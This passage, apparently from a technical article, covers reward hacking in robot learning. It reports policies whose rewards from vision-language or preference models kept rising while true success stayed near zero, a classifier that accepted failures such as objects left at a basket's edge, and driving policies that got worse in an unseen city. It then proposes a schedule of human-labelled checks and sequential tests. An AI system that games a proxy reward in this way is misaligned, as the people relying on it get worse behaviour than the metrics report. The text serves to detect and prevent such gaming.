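Other experiments measured only whether the task succeeded. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy that never completed the task even though its rewards from a vision-language model kept rising. In *What Matters to You?* (2023), a manipulation policy earned a high reward from a model trained on human preferences while its true success rate stayed near zero. By contrast, *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) reports that true performance rose with the learned reward throughout training, though this might not have held with longer training.

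*Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) followed the problem over successive rounds of training. A simulated robot attempted a task, a classifier picked out the apparent successes, and the policy trained on them before trying again. In one round, the classifier accepted 65 of the new policy's 196 failures, many of which left the object held at the edge of the basket instead of inside it.

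Despite such errors, the final policies were better than the initial ones on average, and only 5 of 90 rounds appeared to improve the policy while actually making it worse. Replacing the classifier with a general model wasn't an easy solution, because Qwen3-VL-32B accepted only 3% of the failures in that difficult round but rejected 31% of the real successes across the experiment.

A perfectly accurate metric can also mislead if it is measured only under familiar conditions. In the same study, driving policies improved on the scenes used to evaluate them during training but got worse in a city they had never encountered. Even with an exact score on the familiar scenes, 8 of 15 such policies would have been approved.

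### A schedule for checking again

These results suggest checking the metric before training and after every round, not once a year or when somebody becomes suspicious. In the driving experiments by Huang and colleagues, the reported and real gains diverged in the first round. In manipulation, among runs where the gap passed 10 percentage points, it typically did so by the third. A reasonable schedule for a preference metric would be:

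1. Before training, run the current policy and have people label what it did, including the ways it can finish the job but ignore the preference. If an unwanted behavior scores above the average rollout, training will probably make it more common. Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 rollouts for a check like this, and it correctly predicted the result in all nine of their studies. When one behavior mainly replaces another, as in their stacking task, the comparison should be between those two.
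2. Set aside tasks, starting conditions and raters for later tests, and keep them away from anyone who trains the policy or adjusts the metric.
3. After each round, have people judge a random sample of the new policy's rollouts without seeing the scores. Use these labels to calculate the corrected average and the rates of false approvals and false rejections. Label some of the highest-scoring rollouts as well, since training favors whatever they have in common, but leave these extra labels out of the average.
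4. Keep the new policy only if people's judgments show an improvement. If the metric improved and the judgments didn't, return to the old policy and repair the metric.
5. Once labels have helped to repair the metric, use them only for training and collect new ones for the next test.

A hundred labels per round may not be enough for the fourth step. With a standard error of 4.4 points in each round, the difference between two rounds has a standard error of about 6 points, so only a change of 12 points or more could be clearly distinguished from sampling error. It is more efficient to run the old and new policies from the same starting conditions and ask people which rollout they prefer.

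The raters can continue until the result is clear or the budget runs out, but an ordinary significance test isn't valid if researchers check it repeatedly and stop when the result is favorable. Huang and colleagues found that a standard method, checked after every ten driving logs, approved 5.9% of policies with no real improvement instead of the intended 2.5%. They use a sequential test that allows for repeated checks, and they keep the old policy if the result is still undecided. On 76 pairs of driving policies, the sequential test accepted 11 of 12 real improvements and none of 59 changes for the worse.
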